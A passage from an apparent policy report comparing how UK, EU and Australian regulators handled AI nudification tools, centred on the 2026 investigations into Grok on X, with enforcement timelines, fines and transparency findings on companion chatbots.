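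The codes do much less for adult victims of nudification. As eSafety describes them, one group deals with unlawful material such as child abuse, and the other keeps adult material away from children. Neither deals with whether the person in a picture consented. eSafety can order the removal of intimate images posted without consent, but this power does not apply to a nude picture that a man makes of a colleague and keeps to himself.

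### One photograph under three laws

Suppose that in January 2026 somebody uses AI to turn a photograph of a clothed woman into a realistic nude image without her consent. They might ask @grok for it in a public reply on X. Or they might make the image and keep it private, using the standalone Grok app, ChatGPT (assuming its safeguards fail), or an open-weight model, which anybody can download, on a home computer. The table shows whether each country's online safety law applied to the image in each case, with later changes in the last column.

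| Where AI made the image | United Kingdom, January 2026 | European Union, January 2026 | Australia, January 2026 | Changes since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public @grok reply on X | Yes: X must assess the risk and remove the image quickly | Yes: X must assess and reduce the systemic risk | Yes: eSafety can order its removal | UK: making or requesting the image is a crime since 6 February |
| Standalone Grok app | Not its creation; age checks if the app provides pornography | Probably not, unless the app is a "related system" of X | No removal order unless somebody posts it | UK: new creation offence, and a power to extend duties to AI services. EU: ban on AI nudification tools since December. Australia: Age-Restricted Material Codes since 9 March, and new powers over nudification services |
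| ChatGPT | Not its creation; age checks if ChatGPT provides pornography | Doubtful: only general search engine duties, and no search made the image | As for the Grok app | EU: designation on 31 August, with duties due by January 2027, though image generation may fall outside them. Otherwise as for the Grok app |
| Open-weight model on a home computer | No | No | No, though platforms that distribute models have duties | UK: making the image is a crime, but no online service gains a duty |

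British online safety law probably covers parts of ChatGPT, but not the creation of a private picture that involved no search and that nobody shared. ChatGPT's search function appears to be a search service, although Winston Taylor considers the boundary between search and chatbot unsettled. OpenAI also lets users build customised versions of ChatGPT for others. By the reasoning in Ofcom's 2024 letter, that part of ChatGPT would be a user-to-user service.

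All three laws regulate services, so they do not cover a model running on a home computer. The kinds of service listed in Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) all operate online, and a model on somebody's own machine has no provider that Ofcom could order to act. If the person later posts an image made this way on X, X has the same duties as if Grok had made it. Until then, only the person who made it can be held responsible, under criminal law. To act earlier, a regulator would have to turn to the sites that supply the models, and of the three systems, only Australia's standards had a category for those sites.

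The legal position in Australia changes considerably if the photograph shows a child, because the standard for websites and apps then applies to an AI service that could produce the image, whether or not anybody posts it. In Britain, possessing the image would be a crime, but xAI would still have no Part 3 duty for Ofcom to enforce if the picture stayed in the Grok app.

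## Ofcom's investigation of X in the United Kingdom

Ofcom could investigate pictures made with Grok that appeared on X, but not those people made privately in the Grok app. It opened a formal case a week after first contacting the company. Almost eleven months later, at the start of December 2026, Ofcom had neither cleared X nor formally accused it of breaking the law.

### From first contact to a formal case

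In November 2025, more than 30 MPs and peers asked Ofcom to investigate urgently whether X was meeting its duties under the Online Safety Act, according to PoliticsHome. But Ofcom attributes the case it opened in January 2026 to the reports about Grok. It contacted X on 5 January, and X replied by the deadline of 9 January. Ofcom (2026) opened the case on 12 January after an "expedited assessment" of the evidence.

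Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists seven sections of the Act. Sections 9 and 10 require X to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate measures against it, including removing it quickly. Sections 11 and 12 contain similar duties to protect children who use the service, such as using effective age checks to keep pornography from them. Sections 20 and 21 require X to make it easy to report content and to act on complaints. Section 22 requires it to consider users' freedom of expression and privacy.

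Ofcom is also examining whether X updated its risk assessments before making a significant change to its service. X released its image-editing feature on 29 December, and would find it hard to argue that a tool for altering strangers' photographs was not a significant change. Ofcom's case on this point is simple if X has no assessment from before that date. Otherwise, the dispute will be over whether the assessment was "suitable and sufficient", a matter of judgement that could take much longer to settle.

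Outsiders can't tell which of these is true. Ofcom explained in its reply to a *Freedom of Information request* (2026) that companies must complete a risk assessment but need not submit it unless Ofcom formally asks. Ofcom refused to disclose whether X had submitted one, because the law restricts what it can publish about a business it regulates. X had to complete the assessment before the launch, but Ofcom would not automatically have seen it before the harm occurred.

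### How Ofcom gathered evidence

In the week after opening the case, Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information, and it later sent more. Ofcom can fine a company solely for failing to answer such requests accurately, completely and on time.

Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok on 17 February, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. Its researchers planned to use accounts and devices under Ofcom's control in February and March to observe how X and its built-in version of Grok worked, according to Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023), which it updates as it plans new research. By then X had said that it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people, so the audit could test only the changed service, not the one that had caused the scandal. Ofcom's evidence of how Grok behaved in early January has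 to come mainly from X's own records and from what other people saved at the time.

If the evidence is strong enough, Ofcom next issues a provisional notice of contravention, and X can reply before the final decision. Ofcom can then fine the company and order it to take specific steps to comply with the law or remedy the harm.

### The narrowing of the case in October

On 14 October 2026 Ofcom narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content, which it said would help it progress "in a timely and efficient way". It stopped assessing, "at this time", X's compliance with sections 11 and 12 and with the parts of sections 20 and 21 that deal with content harmful to children. Ofcom is still investigating X's compliance with sections 9, 10 and 22 and with the duties on reports and complaints about illegal content.

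Ofcom said it narrowed the investigation because X had repaired the fault in its age gates for pornography, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. It set aside X's duties to protect children from seeing pornography and other harmful material. Ofcom made no findings on whether X had met those duties and said it might return to them if new information emerged. The investigation still covered sexualised images of children, since CSAM is illegal content.

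The repair to X's age gates justifies only part of this decision, because it doesn't show whether X assessed the risks to children before releasing Grok's editing feature, which was one of Ofcom's original questions. Still, it makes sense to put the illegal images first. They caused the scandal, and a finding that X failed to assess the risk they posed would probably draw on much of the same evidence.

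Ofcom said in its update that it was still gathering evidence and examining whether it had reasonable grounds to believe X had broken the law, which is the stage before a provisional notice. Some press coverage made the case sound more advanced. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that the investigation had entered a new phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had met its duties. Ofcom aimed to publish another update later in 2026. As of 2 December, the latest update listed on its case page was dated 14 October, and Ofcom had not announced a provisional notice.

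### Cases against smaller AI services

Ofcom has completed an age-check case against a much smaller AI company, Itai Tech, which ran the nudification site Undress.cc. It has opened another against Novi, which provides the companion chatbot service Joi.com.

| Step | X (Grok) | Itai Tech (Undress.cc) | Novi (Joi.com) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case opened | 12 January 2026 | 9 May 2025 | 15 January 2026 |
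| First binding information request | The week after opening | 24 June 2025 | No date published |
| Provisional notice | None announced by 2 December 2026 | 17 September 2025 | None listed by June 2026 |
| Final decision | None | 20 November 2025 | None listed by June 2026 |
| Fine | None | £50,000, plus £5,000 for not answering the information request | None listed by June 2026 |
| Status | Open, narrowed on 14 October 2026 | Closed 15 January 2026 | Open in June 2026 |

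The Itai Tech case arose from a programme Ofcom started in January 2025 to check whether pornography services were keeping children out, rather than from a scandal. Undress.cc appeared to have no effective age checks. Ofcom gave the company 20 working days to respond to its provisional notice (*Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply*, 2025). When setting the final fine, Ofcom took into account that Itai Tech had blocked UK users shortly after the case opened (Ofcom, 2025). The company paid the fine. It had also applied to strike itself off the UK register of companies, according to BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks*.

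The block is fairly good evidence that enforcement changed Itai Tech's behaviour. It came soon after the investigation began and applied to users with UK internet addresses, and Ofcom says it was a response to the investigation. The evidence would be stronger if Itai Tech gave the same reason.

Ofcom fined Itai Tech because children could access its service, not because the service generated fake nude images of people. The women in those images gained some protection in Britain only because the company chose to withdraw from the country instead of adding age checks.

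Novi's service had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, according to SCL, far more than its British audience suggests. Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd's compliance* (2026) cites sections 12 and 36 of the Act. Both are in Part 3, not Part 5, so Ofcom seems to be treating Joi.com as a user-to-user service. Section 36 also requires a company to keep a written record of its assessment of whether children can access the service, so Novi may have broken the law by failing to keep one, even if few children used the site.

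Ofcom took 131 days to issue Itai Tech with a provisional notice and 195 days to reach a final decision, even though the company had already blocked British users. At the same pace, X would have received a provisional notice in late May 2026 and a final decision in late July. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Ofcom because the Itai Tech case was simpler. Anyone can visit a website and see whether it asks for proof of age, but to judge X, Ofcom has to establish what the company foresaw, what it could reasonably have done, and how quickly it removed images from a very large network.

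### X's promises on hate and terror content

In December 2025 Ofcom began checking how the largest social networks dealt with reports of illegal hate and terror content. On 15 May 2026, while the separate Grok case continued, it accepted several public commitments from X (Ofcom, 2026). X agreed to review suspected illegal posts within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. Both targets apply over three-month periods and cover only posts that people report through X's dedicated UK tool. X also agreed to consult experts about its reporting system and to block UK access to accounts reported for illegal terrorist content if it found that banned terrorist organisations ran them.

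Under its commitments on illegal content, X must send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year. Ofcom confirmed to Figueiredo (2026) that these commitments are separate from the Grok investigation (*X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says*). The quarterly data therefore do not show whether X has dealt with Grok's sexual images.

X met its review targets in the first report, which Ofcom discussed on 14 October. But Ofcom was still concerned about how effectively X took illegal content down, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*. The targets measure how quickly X reviews reported content, so a company could meet them by promptly deciding to leave illegal posts online. A target for correct decisions would reveal much more about users' safety, but it would be harder to add because Ofcom would need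 to check a sample of posts itself.

Ofcom's negotiations with X produced numerical targets on hate content about five months after its checks began, while the Grok case had produced no decision after nearly eleven months. This was partly because X could make a promise about hate content without admitting a breach, and Ofcom could accept it without proving one. Public pressure may also have helped. CCDH's Imran Ahmed linked X's promises to "sustained campaigning" since an attack on a Manchester synagogue in October 2025, according to The Next Web's *Musk’s X commits to UK regulator on hate speech*.

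A similar agreement on Grok could require X to publish how often Grok refuses requests for sexualised images and how often it fails to. Those figures would be useful for monitoring the service now, but the agreement would cover only future conduct. Only the investigation can establish whether X assessed the editing feature before releasing it, and other companies planning AI features would learn from the answer what Ofcom expects of them.

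### Does the process have to be this slow?

On the day the case opened, the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, said that the public and above all the victims "will not accept any delay", according to Roch Valley Radio's *Ofcom investigating X*. Three weeks later, Ofcom said that investigations typically take months and that a fair process ensures its final decisions are "robust, effective, and that they stick". If Ofcom skipped steps and a court overturned its decision, the victims would have waited without getting a lasting result.

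Companies challenge Ofcom over much smaller matters than a finding of guilt, including requests for data. In February 2026, separately from the Grok case, Ofcom required Meta, TikTok and X to provide figures on how many posts they had removed or restricted and how many users had seen harmful content. All three went to court. *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that X described the notice as the most burdensome it had received from any regulator, and that TikTok argued Ofcom had bypassed a separate monitoring regime with its own safeguards. Ofcom said it had narrowed its request before the notices took effect.

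The High Court rejected the challenge on 30 October, including the argument that the requests were disproportionate (The Straits Times, *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety*, 2026). The ruling strengthens Ofcom's position when it asks for information, but it came about eight months after the notices. X went to court over a request for statistics, so it would very likely contest a decision that could cost it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

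Ofcom's argument is therefore a good reason to take care over a *final* decision, but it explains less well why Ofcom has not issued a provisional notice. A provisional notice requires only reasonable grounds and lets the company correct mistakes before Ofcom decides. A poorly prepared notice might be easy for X to challenge, and Ofcom could have to redo the work. But Ofcom has not said publicly what evidence it still needs, so outsiders cannot tell whether the delay comes from the difficulty of the case, slow answers from X, or a shortage of staff.

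X announced changes to Grok three days after the case opened, so the January version did not keep running during the delay. But the victims still have no ruling on whether X failed to protect them.

### Why Ofcom did not ask a court to block X

Only a court can order a site to be blocked, and the Act sets strict conditions, so blocking may not be a quick alternative to a slow investigation. *Ofcom fines adult website provider £1 million* (2025), a note by the law firm Lewis Silkin, warns that getting an order may take a long time, during which a harmful site stays available.

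Oliver Griffiths, who heads Ofcom's online safety work, explained the limits on seeking court orders in a letter titled *Online Safety Act*, sent to a House of Lords committee on 6 October 2026. Ofcom can begin the court process only while a service is still breaking the law. A site that blocks British users can therefore avoid an order, even if it could easily make itself available again. Ofcom also can't obtain an order merely because a company hasn't paid its fine.

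The Act allows interim orders before an investigation ends. To obtain one, Ofcom must show that the company is likely to be in breach and that the harm is too serious to wait for the investigation to finish. Griffiths says that in practice this requires about as much evidence as a full order, so seeking an interim order avoids little of the work that makes full orders slow.

These conditions would have made it hard to block X over Grok. Ofcom had hardly begun to collect evidence before 15 January, and after that date X could tell a court that it had already acted. Ofcom could have answered that an inadequate risk assessment was a continuing breach, or that the new measures did not work. The News International cites Reuters' finding that Grok still made sexualised images on request, even when users said the people shown had not consented. But Ofcom would also have had to persuade the court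 that blocking was proportionate, even though it would cut British users off from a whole social network whose content was nearly all lawful.

Ofcom has called blocking a significant intervention that it is unlikely to make routinely because of the effect on freedom of expression. It has been more willing to threaten a suicide forum with blocking. In January 2026, it said it was prepared to go to court swiftly if any breach continued, but only after the forum's provider had been given time to respond to a provisional decision. If Ofcom had followed the same steps with X, it could not have applied for a blocking order in December, because it had not issued a provisional notice.

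Griffiths proposes letting Ofcom apply for a court order before a breach resumes, and for an interim order when it has grounds to *suspect* a breach and the risk is urgent and serious. Because courts would still make these orders, Griffiths also suggests letting Ofcom itself require a company to take temporary action in urgent cases, with limits and safeguards.

This last power would be the most useful in a case like Grok. Ofcom could order X to switch off one image-editing feature for UK users during an investigation, which would restrict far less lawful speech than blocking the network. Such an order would risk stopping a lawful feature on weak evidence, so a short time limit and a quick right of appeal would be important. Even if Ofcom had used this power on 5 January, when it first contacted X, the feature would already have been available for a week.

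## The European Commission's proceedings against X over Grok

The European Commission opened its case about Grok on 26 January 2026, two weeks after Ofcom. By early December 2026 the Commission, like Ofcom, had not formally accused X of a breach over Grok. The Commission has finished other cases under the Digital Services Act, including one against X, and these give some idea of how long this one might take.

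### What the Commission is investigating

The new case concerns the Grok functions inside X. Under Article 34 of the Act, the Commission is examining whether X properly assessed the risks of adding them, including the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. Under Article 35, it is examining whether X did enough to reduce those risks. That article requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, which can include changing a service's design, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 35 DSA*. The Commission is also examining whether X sent it a special risk report before deploying Grok functions that critically changed X's risks.

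In its announcement, reprinted by IT-Online, the Commission wrote that the risks "seem to have materialised" and promised to investigate "as a matter of priority". Once the Commission opens formal proceedings, national regulators lose their powers under the Act over the same suspected breaches. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which supervises X because X's EU company is in Ireland, is therefore only assisting with the Grok case. It can still act under Irish law, and in September 2026 it opened an investigation into X's age checks under Ireland's separate Online Safety Code, according to its *Investigation commenced into X under Online Safety Code* (2026).

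On the day it opened the Grok case, the Commission also extended its December 2023 case, which covers X's recommender. X had just announced a switch to a recommender based on Grok. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* reports that X published the code on 20 January and the new system replaces manually designed features with machine-learning predictions. The Commission wants to know whether X assessed the risks of the switch.

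The part of the inquiry about X's recommender has a firmer legal basis than the part about the chatbot, because a recommender is plainly one of the "related systems" that X has to assess. But harm may be harder to show, since the harm in a fake nude picture is obvious, while a change in what millions of people see in their feeds is visible only in data that X holds.

### The report due before launch

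Article 34 requires a platform to assess any function likely to have a critical impact before launching it, and Article 42 requires the platform to send that assessment to the Commission. The Commission did not begin to enforce either duty against X until four weeks after the image-editing feature came out.

The Commission's announcement cites Article 42(2) for the duty to report, apparently by mistake. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 42 DSA* shows that Article 42(2) concerns the staff a platform assigns to content moderation in each language. The Commission's Q&A, *Audit reports under Digital Services Act*, places the duty in Article 42(4).

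The deadline is also less clear than the announcement suggests. The Commission wrote that X had to send its report before deployment, but according to its questions and answers, a platform must send such a report "without undue delay upon completion". A company that finished its assessment the night before a launch could argue that it was allowed to send the report a few days later.

If X sent nothing, the deadline hardly matters, and the Commission should have been able to spot the breach without a scandal. Unlike Ofcom, the Commission is supposed to receive the assessment without asking for it. When X released the editing feature on 29 December 2025, the Commission only needed to notice the launch and check whether a report had arrived. It had already sent X a request for information about Grok on 19 September, with questions about antisemitic posts that @grok had generated in the middle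 of the year.

Bennett (2026), in *Why Europe Could Block X Over Grok Scandal But Probably Won't*, makes a similar criticism of both regulators. Bennett, who used to head Ofcom's international work on online safety, writes that researchers had warned about Grok and intimate images, and that Grok's integration into X should have caused alarm. He wants regulators to examine companies' risk assessments much more closely when they add generative AI to a platform.

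X's best defence is probably that the editing feature did not meet the threshold. Grok had been part of X since 2024 and could already generate images, so X could describe the December release as a small addition to a familiar tool. The Commission would have to show that a critical impact was *likely* when X launched the feature, without relying on what happened next. The September request helps the Commission, because X knew by then that it regarded @grok's output as a possible risk.

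The public may eventually learn whether X wrote a special report about the editing feature, because the Commission expects platforms to publish such reports, with any deletions clearly marked, alongside their annual risk reports. If one exists, it should appear with the annual reports that follow those of November 2025.

### Which tools the Commission has used

The Act gives the Commission a series of tools, and on Grok it has publicly used only those for gathering evidence.

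| Tool | What it does | Use on Grok by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Makes X answer questions | Sent on 19 September 2025, before the scandal |
| Order to keep documents | Stops X from deleting evidence | Extended on 8 January 2026 to cover Grok material until the end of the year |
| Interviews and inspections | Let officials question people and examine records | None announced |
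| Interim measures | Impose temporary requirements in urgent cases | Threatened in January 2026; none announced |
| Preliminary findings | Accuse X formally and let it reply | None announced |
| Binding commitments | Let X promise a remedy before any decision | None announced |
| Non-compliance decision | Finds a breach; can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | None |

The order to preserve documents expanded an earlier one about X's algorithms and illegal content, according to The Decoder's *EU orders X to preserve all Grok-related documents through 2026*. The order expires at the end of December 2026, so the Commission will need to renew it if it has not collected everything it wants by then.

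Interim measures were the obvious tool in January. Bennett explains that the Commission can impose them when it has initial grounds to believe there is a breach and users are at urgent risk of serious damage. The Act doesn't define what they may include. Bennett thinks legislators had blocking in mind, but argues that blocking X would probably have failed. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a block must be strictly targeted so that people can still reach lawful information. Users could also get around a block with a virtual private network, and the Commission would have needed regulators across 27 countries to cooperate.

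An order to switch off one image tool would avoid most of these difficulties. The Commission seems to have considered something similar, because it warned that it might impose interim measures "in the absence of meaningful adjustments to the X service". But X had announced changes to Grok earlier that month, which weakened the case that the matter was still urgent. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier promised to use the "full enforcement toolbox" if the changes didn't work, according to Reuters' *EU will carefully assess X's promised changes to Grok, spokesperson says* (2026). The Commission has not published a finding on whether the changes worked.

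Courts can act faster than the Commission. On 19 February, the Dutch organisation Offlimits applied to the District Court of Amsterdam (2026) for interim relief over Grok's images of undressed people and of child abuse. The court ruled five weeks later, on 26 March.

On 3 December, more than ten months after the Commission opened its investigation, Vergnolle still described the outcome as pending.

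### How long other cases took and how they ended

The case the Commission opened against X in December 2023 is the closest guide to how long the Grok case might take. The Commission issued preliminary findings on 12 July 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission's preliminary findings following investigation into X*. It fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, almost two years after opening the case. At that pace, the Grok case would have reached preliminary findings in August 2026 and would end in January 2028.

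The fine covered only the simpler parts of the 2023 case. The Commission found that X's blue checkmarks misled users about which accounts were verified, that X's public archive of advertisements was inadequate, and that X obstructed researchers who wanted public data. Officials could check much of this by using the service. The Commission had not yet decided the parts about illegal content and the recommender system, which are closer to the Grok case, when it extended the investigation in January 2026.

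The Commission's fines on two shopping platforms also show how it judges risk assessments. It fined Temu €200 million after finding that the company had relied on general information about online shopping instead of examining its own service (Center for Countering Digital Hate, *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, 2026). In July 2026 it fined AliExpress €550 million, the largest penalty under the Act so far.

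*AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) reports that AliExpress had failed to check whether it had enough staff to review suspect listings, and that it judged its moderation by a single measure that made the results look good. Counterfeit clothing and unsafe toys stayed on sale for weeks after being flagged, and the site's recommender promoted illegal products. X is open to similar criticism because it relied on user reports when it rated CSAM a low risk.

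A company that is fined must also fix the problem, so the case continues after the fine. After the December 2025 decision, X had 60 working days to tell the Commission what it would do about its checkmarks and 90 to deal with the other two breaches, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. X had proposed a remedy for the checkmarks by 12 March, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says* (2026).

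In July the Commission approved X's plan for the rest. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will improve its advertisement archive, give eligible researchers free access to public data, and stop forbidding them to collect it automatically. An outside auditor will check the changes. X has six months to make them, so researchers may get proper access in January 2027, three years after the case began. Outside researchers counted Grok's images when the scandal broke, so better access should make a future incident on X easier to measure.

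### X's challenge in court

On 16 February 2026, two X companies, their parent X.AI Holdings and Elon Musk brought three separate cases against the fine at the EU's General Court, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. They are the first challenge to a fine under the Act.

EUR-Lex's *X.AI Holdings v Commission* (2026) summarises eight arguments by the parent company, which is based in Nevada. Three of them concern who can be liable. The Commission treated Musk, X.AI Holdings and the X companies as a single economic entity and held them jointly responsible as the provider of X. X.AI Holdings argues that the Act doesn't allow this, that the Commission never designated it, and that part of the fine covers a period before the company existed.

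The answer matters for Grok because xAI develops the chatbot, while a different company runs X in Europe. If the court accepts the argument, the Commission could still pursue X's Irish company for what it allowed onto its platform, but would have more trouble reaching the businesses that built the tool and decided how permissive to make it.

X.AI Holdings also says the Commission relied on undisclosed evidence and refused full access to the file. If the court agrees, the Commission will have to be more careful in all its investigations, including the one into Grok, and they could become even slower. The arguments about checkmarks, the advertising archive and researchers' data have little to do with image generation.

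### Pressure from the US government

PPC Land reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the €120 million fine an attack on "all American tech platforms and the American people", and that the US ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, called it excessive. The Trump administration also barred five Europeans from entering the United States.

On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had applied to support X's court challenge, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate said the Commission was trying to extend its authority to American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". Regnier replied the next day that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws to protect its citizens, and that the Commission had plenty of evidence and would defend its decision. He added that "nothing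 will change because of a DSA case", referring to wider relations with Washington.

Shumate's argument is weaker for X than for X.AI Holdings. X has an Irish company and at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it is hard to argue that it does not operate there. The argument also supports X.AI Holdings' claim that the Commission fined the wrong business.

### The free-speech objection

X's supporters make a broader argument than the Justice Department. Alliance Defending Freedom (ADF), an American legal group, argues in *X v. The European Commission* that large platforms are "the modern public square" and that the Act was "built for global speech control". Adina Portaru of ADF's international arm argues more cautiously in Brussels Signal's *Musk's X to challenge €120 million DSA fine in top European court* (2026) that the case depends on whether the Commission's "enormous powers" are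 compatible with the rule of law.

This objection doesn't depend on anybody in Brussels wanting to censor. The Act requires platforms to assess "any actual or foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, which could cover a great deal. The Commission interprets that duty, investigates the company and sets the fine. A platform that can't tell how much moderation is enough has good reason to do too much, because it is more likely to be fined over illegal posts it leaves up than over lawful ones it removes. If it applies one policy worldwide, Americans may have lawful posts removed because of a law they had no say in.

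Very little of this applies to CSAM, which is illegal in the United States too, and Grok's refusal to generate it does not suppress any lawful opinion. The Commission has also imposed larger fines on two shopping sites over illegal goods, which fits poorly with ADF's claim that it is targeting X because X favours free speech.

But children appeared in fewer than 1% of the sexualised images in CCDH's sample. Many of the others showed adults in swimwear, and a filter strict enough to stop men from undressing strangers will also refuse some jokes about politicians. For these images, freedom of expression has to be weighed, as the Act allows. Article 34 lists it among the rights to consider (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*, 2022), and Article 35 requires platforms to give "particular consideration" to how their safeguards affect such rights.

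The objection is therefore weakest against the duty to write and submit a risk report, which doesn't remove anyone's posts. It is much stronger against the inquiry into the recommender, because a regulator with views on how a feed should rank posts could influence which lawful political opinions people see. The Commission is handling the recommender in the 2023 case and the chatbot in the new one, so a court could reject one decision and uphold the other.

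The rule-of-law complaint doesn't depend on the content involved. If the Commission hid evidence from a company, the procedure would be unfair even in a case about child abuse. The General Court can correct an unfair procedure, but only after the Commission has made its decision.

Vergnolle worries instead that if the Commission can't secure real consequences in a case about CSAM, where illegality is least in doubt, it will struggle even more with contested risks such as disinformation and addictive design.

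### Has the pressure slowed or softened enforcement?

Vergnolle writes that European regulators face "intense pressure" from Washington to scale back. She cites no decision that the Commission delayed or weakened as a result, so any evidence that the pressure had an effect has to come from the Commission's conduct.

The July 2026 plan is the best evidence that the Commission softened its approach. Before approving it, the Commission consulted the Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators. The Board found the proposed changes only partly adequate and the audit measures too weak, and concluded that the plan was insufficient. The Commission accepted it a month later, after clarifying several points that X had to consider. It may have preferred an imperfect plan to months of further argument, but it was more lenient than the national regulators wanted, in a case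 that the US government had loudly condemned. If the Commission was trying to placate the US government, it failed, because the Justice Department backed X in court two months later.

The pattern of fines also raises some suspicion. AliExpress was the third platform fined under the Act, after X and Temu, so the two fines that followed Rubio's attack both fell on Chinese-owned companies. This is a very small sample, and those cases may simply have been ready first.

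Other evidence suggests that the Commission has not fully retreated. It opened the Grok case seven weeks after the fine that had angered Washington. It issued preliminary findings against Meta in July over the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook, and again on 3 December over scam advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Between those two findings, it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. However, a company pays nothing as a result of preliminary findings unless a fine follows.

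The lack of progress on Grok is weak evidence of political interference, because the Commission is slow in other cases too. It opened the Meta case in April 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office, and took more than two and a half years to reach its findings on scam advertisements. However, it took less than seven months to reach preliminary findings against X in the earlier case, and it had called the Grok investigation a priority. A final decision against Meta or X would be a much better test than anything the Commission has done so far, because it would show whether the Commission is still willing to fine a large American company.

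## Australia's graded orders to AI services

Australia's eSafety Commissioner got quicker results from much smaller companies while Ofcom and the European Commission were still gathering evidence about Grok. Between November 2025 and June 2026, six nudification services withdrew from Australia after eSafety took action against the companies that ran them. eSafety can take increasingly severe steps, but these cases ended at an early one, and no court had fined any of the companies.

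### From a letter to a delisting notice

The table lists the steps roughly in order of severity. It draws on eSafety's published enforcement options and *Log 207 Document Set* (2026), which contains briefing papers for parliamentary hearings.

| Step | What it does | What happens if the company ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | Raises a concern or asks for information | Nothing directly |
| Compulsory transparency notice | Makes the company report on how it meets the Basic Online Safety Expectations | Penalty of up to A$825,000 a day |
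| Formal warning | States that the company has broken a code or standard | eSafety can move to a later step |
| Direction to comply | Orders the company to follow an industry code | eSafety can ask the Federal Court for a penalty |
| Enforceable undertaking | Records the company's promise to take specified actions | eSafety can ask the court to enforce the promise |
| Civil penalty | Makes the company pay, by court order, up to A$49.5 million at the time of these cases | The company is in breach of a court order |
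| Delisting notice | Makes search engines remove links to the service | The search engine is liable, not the service |

Letters have become less effective. eSafety once asked X, through X's portal for legal requests, to check a user's post against X's own rules, and X hid the post in Australia. In February 2026 the Full Federal Court upheld a ruling that this informal request was a decision the user could challenge. eSafety now says in its letters about individual posts that any action is voluntary. It has also noticed more companies refusing to act on content without a formal notice.

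A transparency notice legally requires a company to answer eSafety's questions, but eSafety can't penalise the company for falling short of the Expectations. A company with very poor safeguards therefore complies with the notice if it describes them truthfully.

The order of the middle steps depends on whether the company broke a standard or a code. In a 2025 case about a standard, eSafety called a formal warning the first step in its enforcement process. In 2026 it used almost the same words for a direction to comply, in a case about a code. Under a code, a direction has to come before any penalty.

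None of eSafety's published undertakings are from AI companies, but the one from Roblox shows what an undertaking can require. According to The Straits Times' *Australia secures court-enforceable child safety undertaking from Roblox* (2026), Roblox had three months to make its changes and must pay for an independent audit of its safety measures, the first that eSafety has required of a technology company.

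Delisting doesn't need the offending company's cooperation, so it is useful against companies that don't respond to regulators. Pressure on app stores has the same advantage. In 2025 eSafety warned OmeTV, an app that connects strangers by video, and then reminded Apple and Google of their own duties. Both removed the app, according to eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026).

### Nudification sites used on schoolchildren

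On 2 September 2025 eSafety issued a formal warning to a UK-based company that ran two of the world's most visited nudification sites. The sites received about 100,000 visits a month from Australia, and eSafety had found that schoolchildren were using them to make sexual images of their classmates. The sites advertised that they could undress "any girl" and offered a "schoolgirl" option. eSafety didn't name the company or the sites, to avoid promoting them, which also makes its account harder for outsiders to check.

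The company had broken the part of the standard that requires AI services to disrupt and deter CSAM. About twelve weeks later it withdrew three services from Australia, as Cyber Daily's *UK-based ‘nudify’ app maker blocks Australian access* (2025) reported on 27 November.

The withdrawal followed the legal step and applied only in Australia, which meets two of the three conditions for crediting a rule with a change. The third, the company's own reason, is missing. A week before the warning, the Australian government had announced that it would consult on new powers against nudification services, so the company may have been worried about a future Australian law as well as the existing one.

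By May 2026 the three services were back under a new owner, with compulsory age checks, according to eSafety (2026). Age checks make sense for the problem in schools, where the users were children. But they don't stop an adult from uploading a photograph of a child, and the original breach was a failure to prevent CSAM, whoever made it. eSafety says the services have "additional safety measures" but describes only the age checks, so it is unclear whether the services now reject pictures of children.

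eSafety also approached a supplier of the underlying technology. Australians had downloaded models from Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, and used them to make CSAM that depicted real children. After eSafety raised this, Hugging Face changed its terms to require account holders to reduce the risk that people will misuse the models they upload, according to eSafety. Hugging Face must enforce the new terms when it learns of a breach. This could make harmful models harder to find, but it can't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

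### What four companion chatbot companies disclosed

On 16 October 2025 eSafety sent transparency notices to the companies behind the companion chatbots Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. The companies had to explain how they protected children between July and September that year. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, published in March 2026, summarises their answers.

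| | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on users' prompts for new CSAM | All relevant models | None on 22% of models | None on 44% of models; keyword list on the rest | None on 33% of models |
| Checks on the chatbot's output for new CSAM | All relevant models | None on 11% of models | None | None on 50% of models |
| Trust and safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 dedicated, out of 7 employees |
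| Tested all models for safety failures | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Directed users to help when prompts mentioned self-harm | Yes | No, according to eSafety | No | No |
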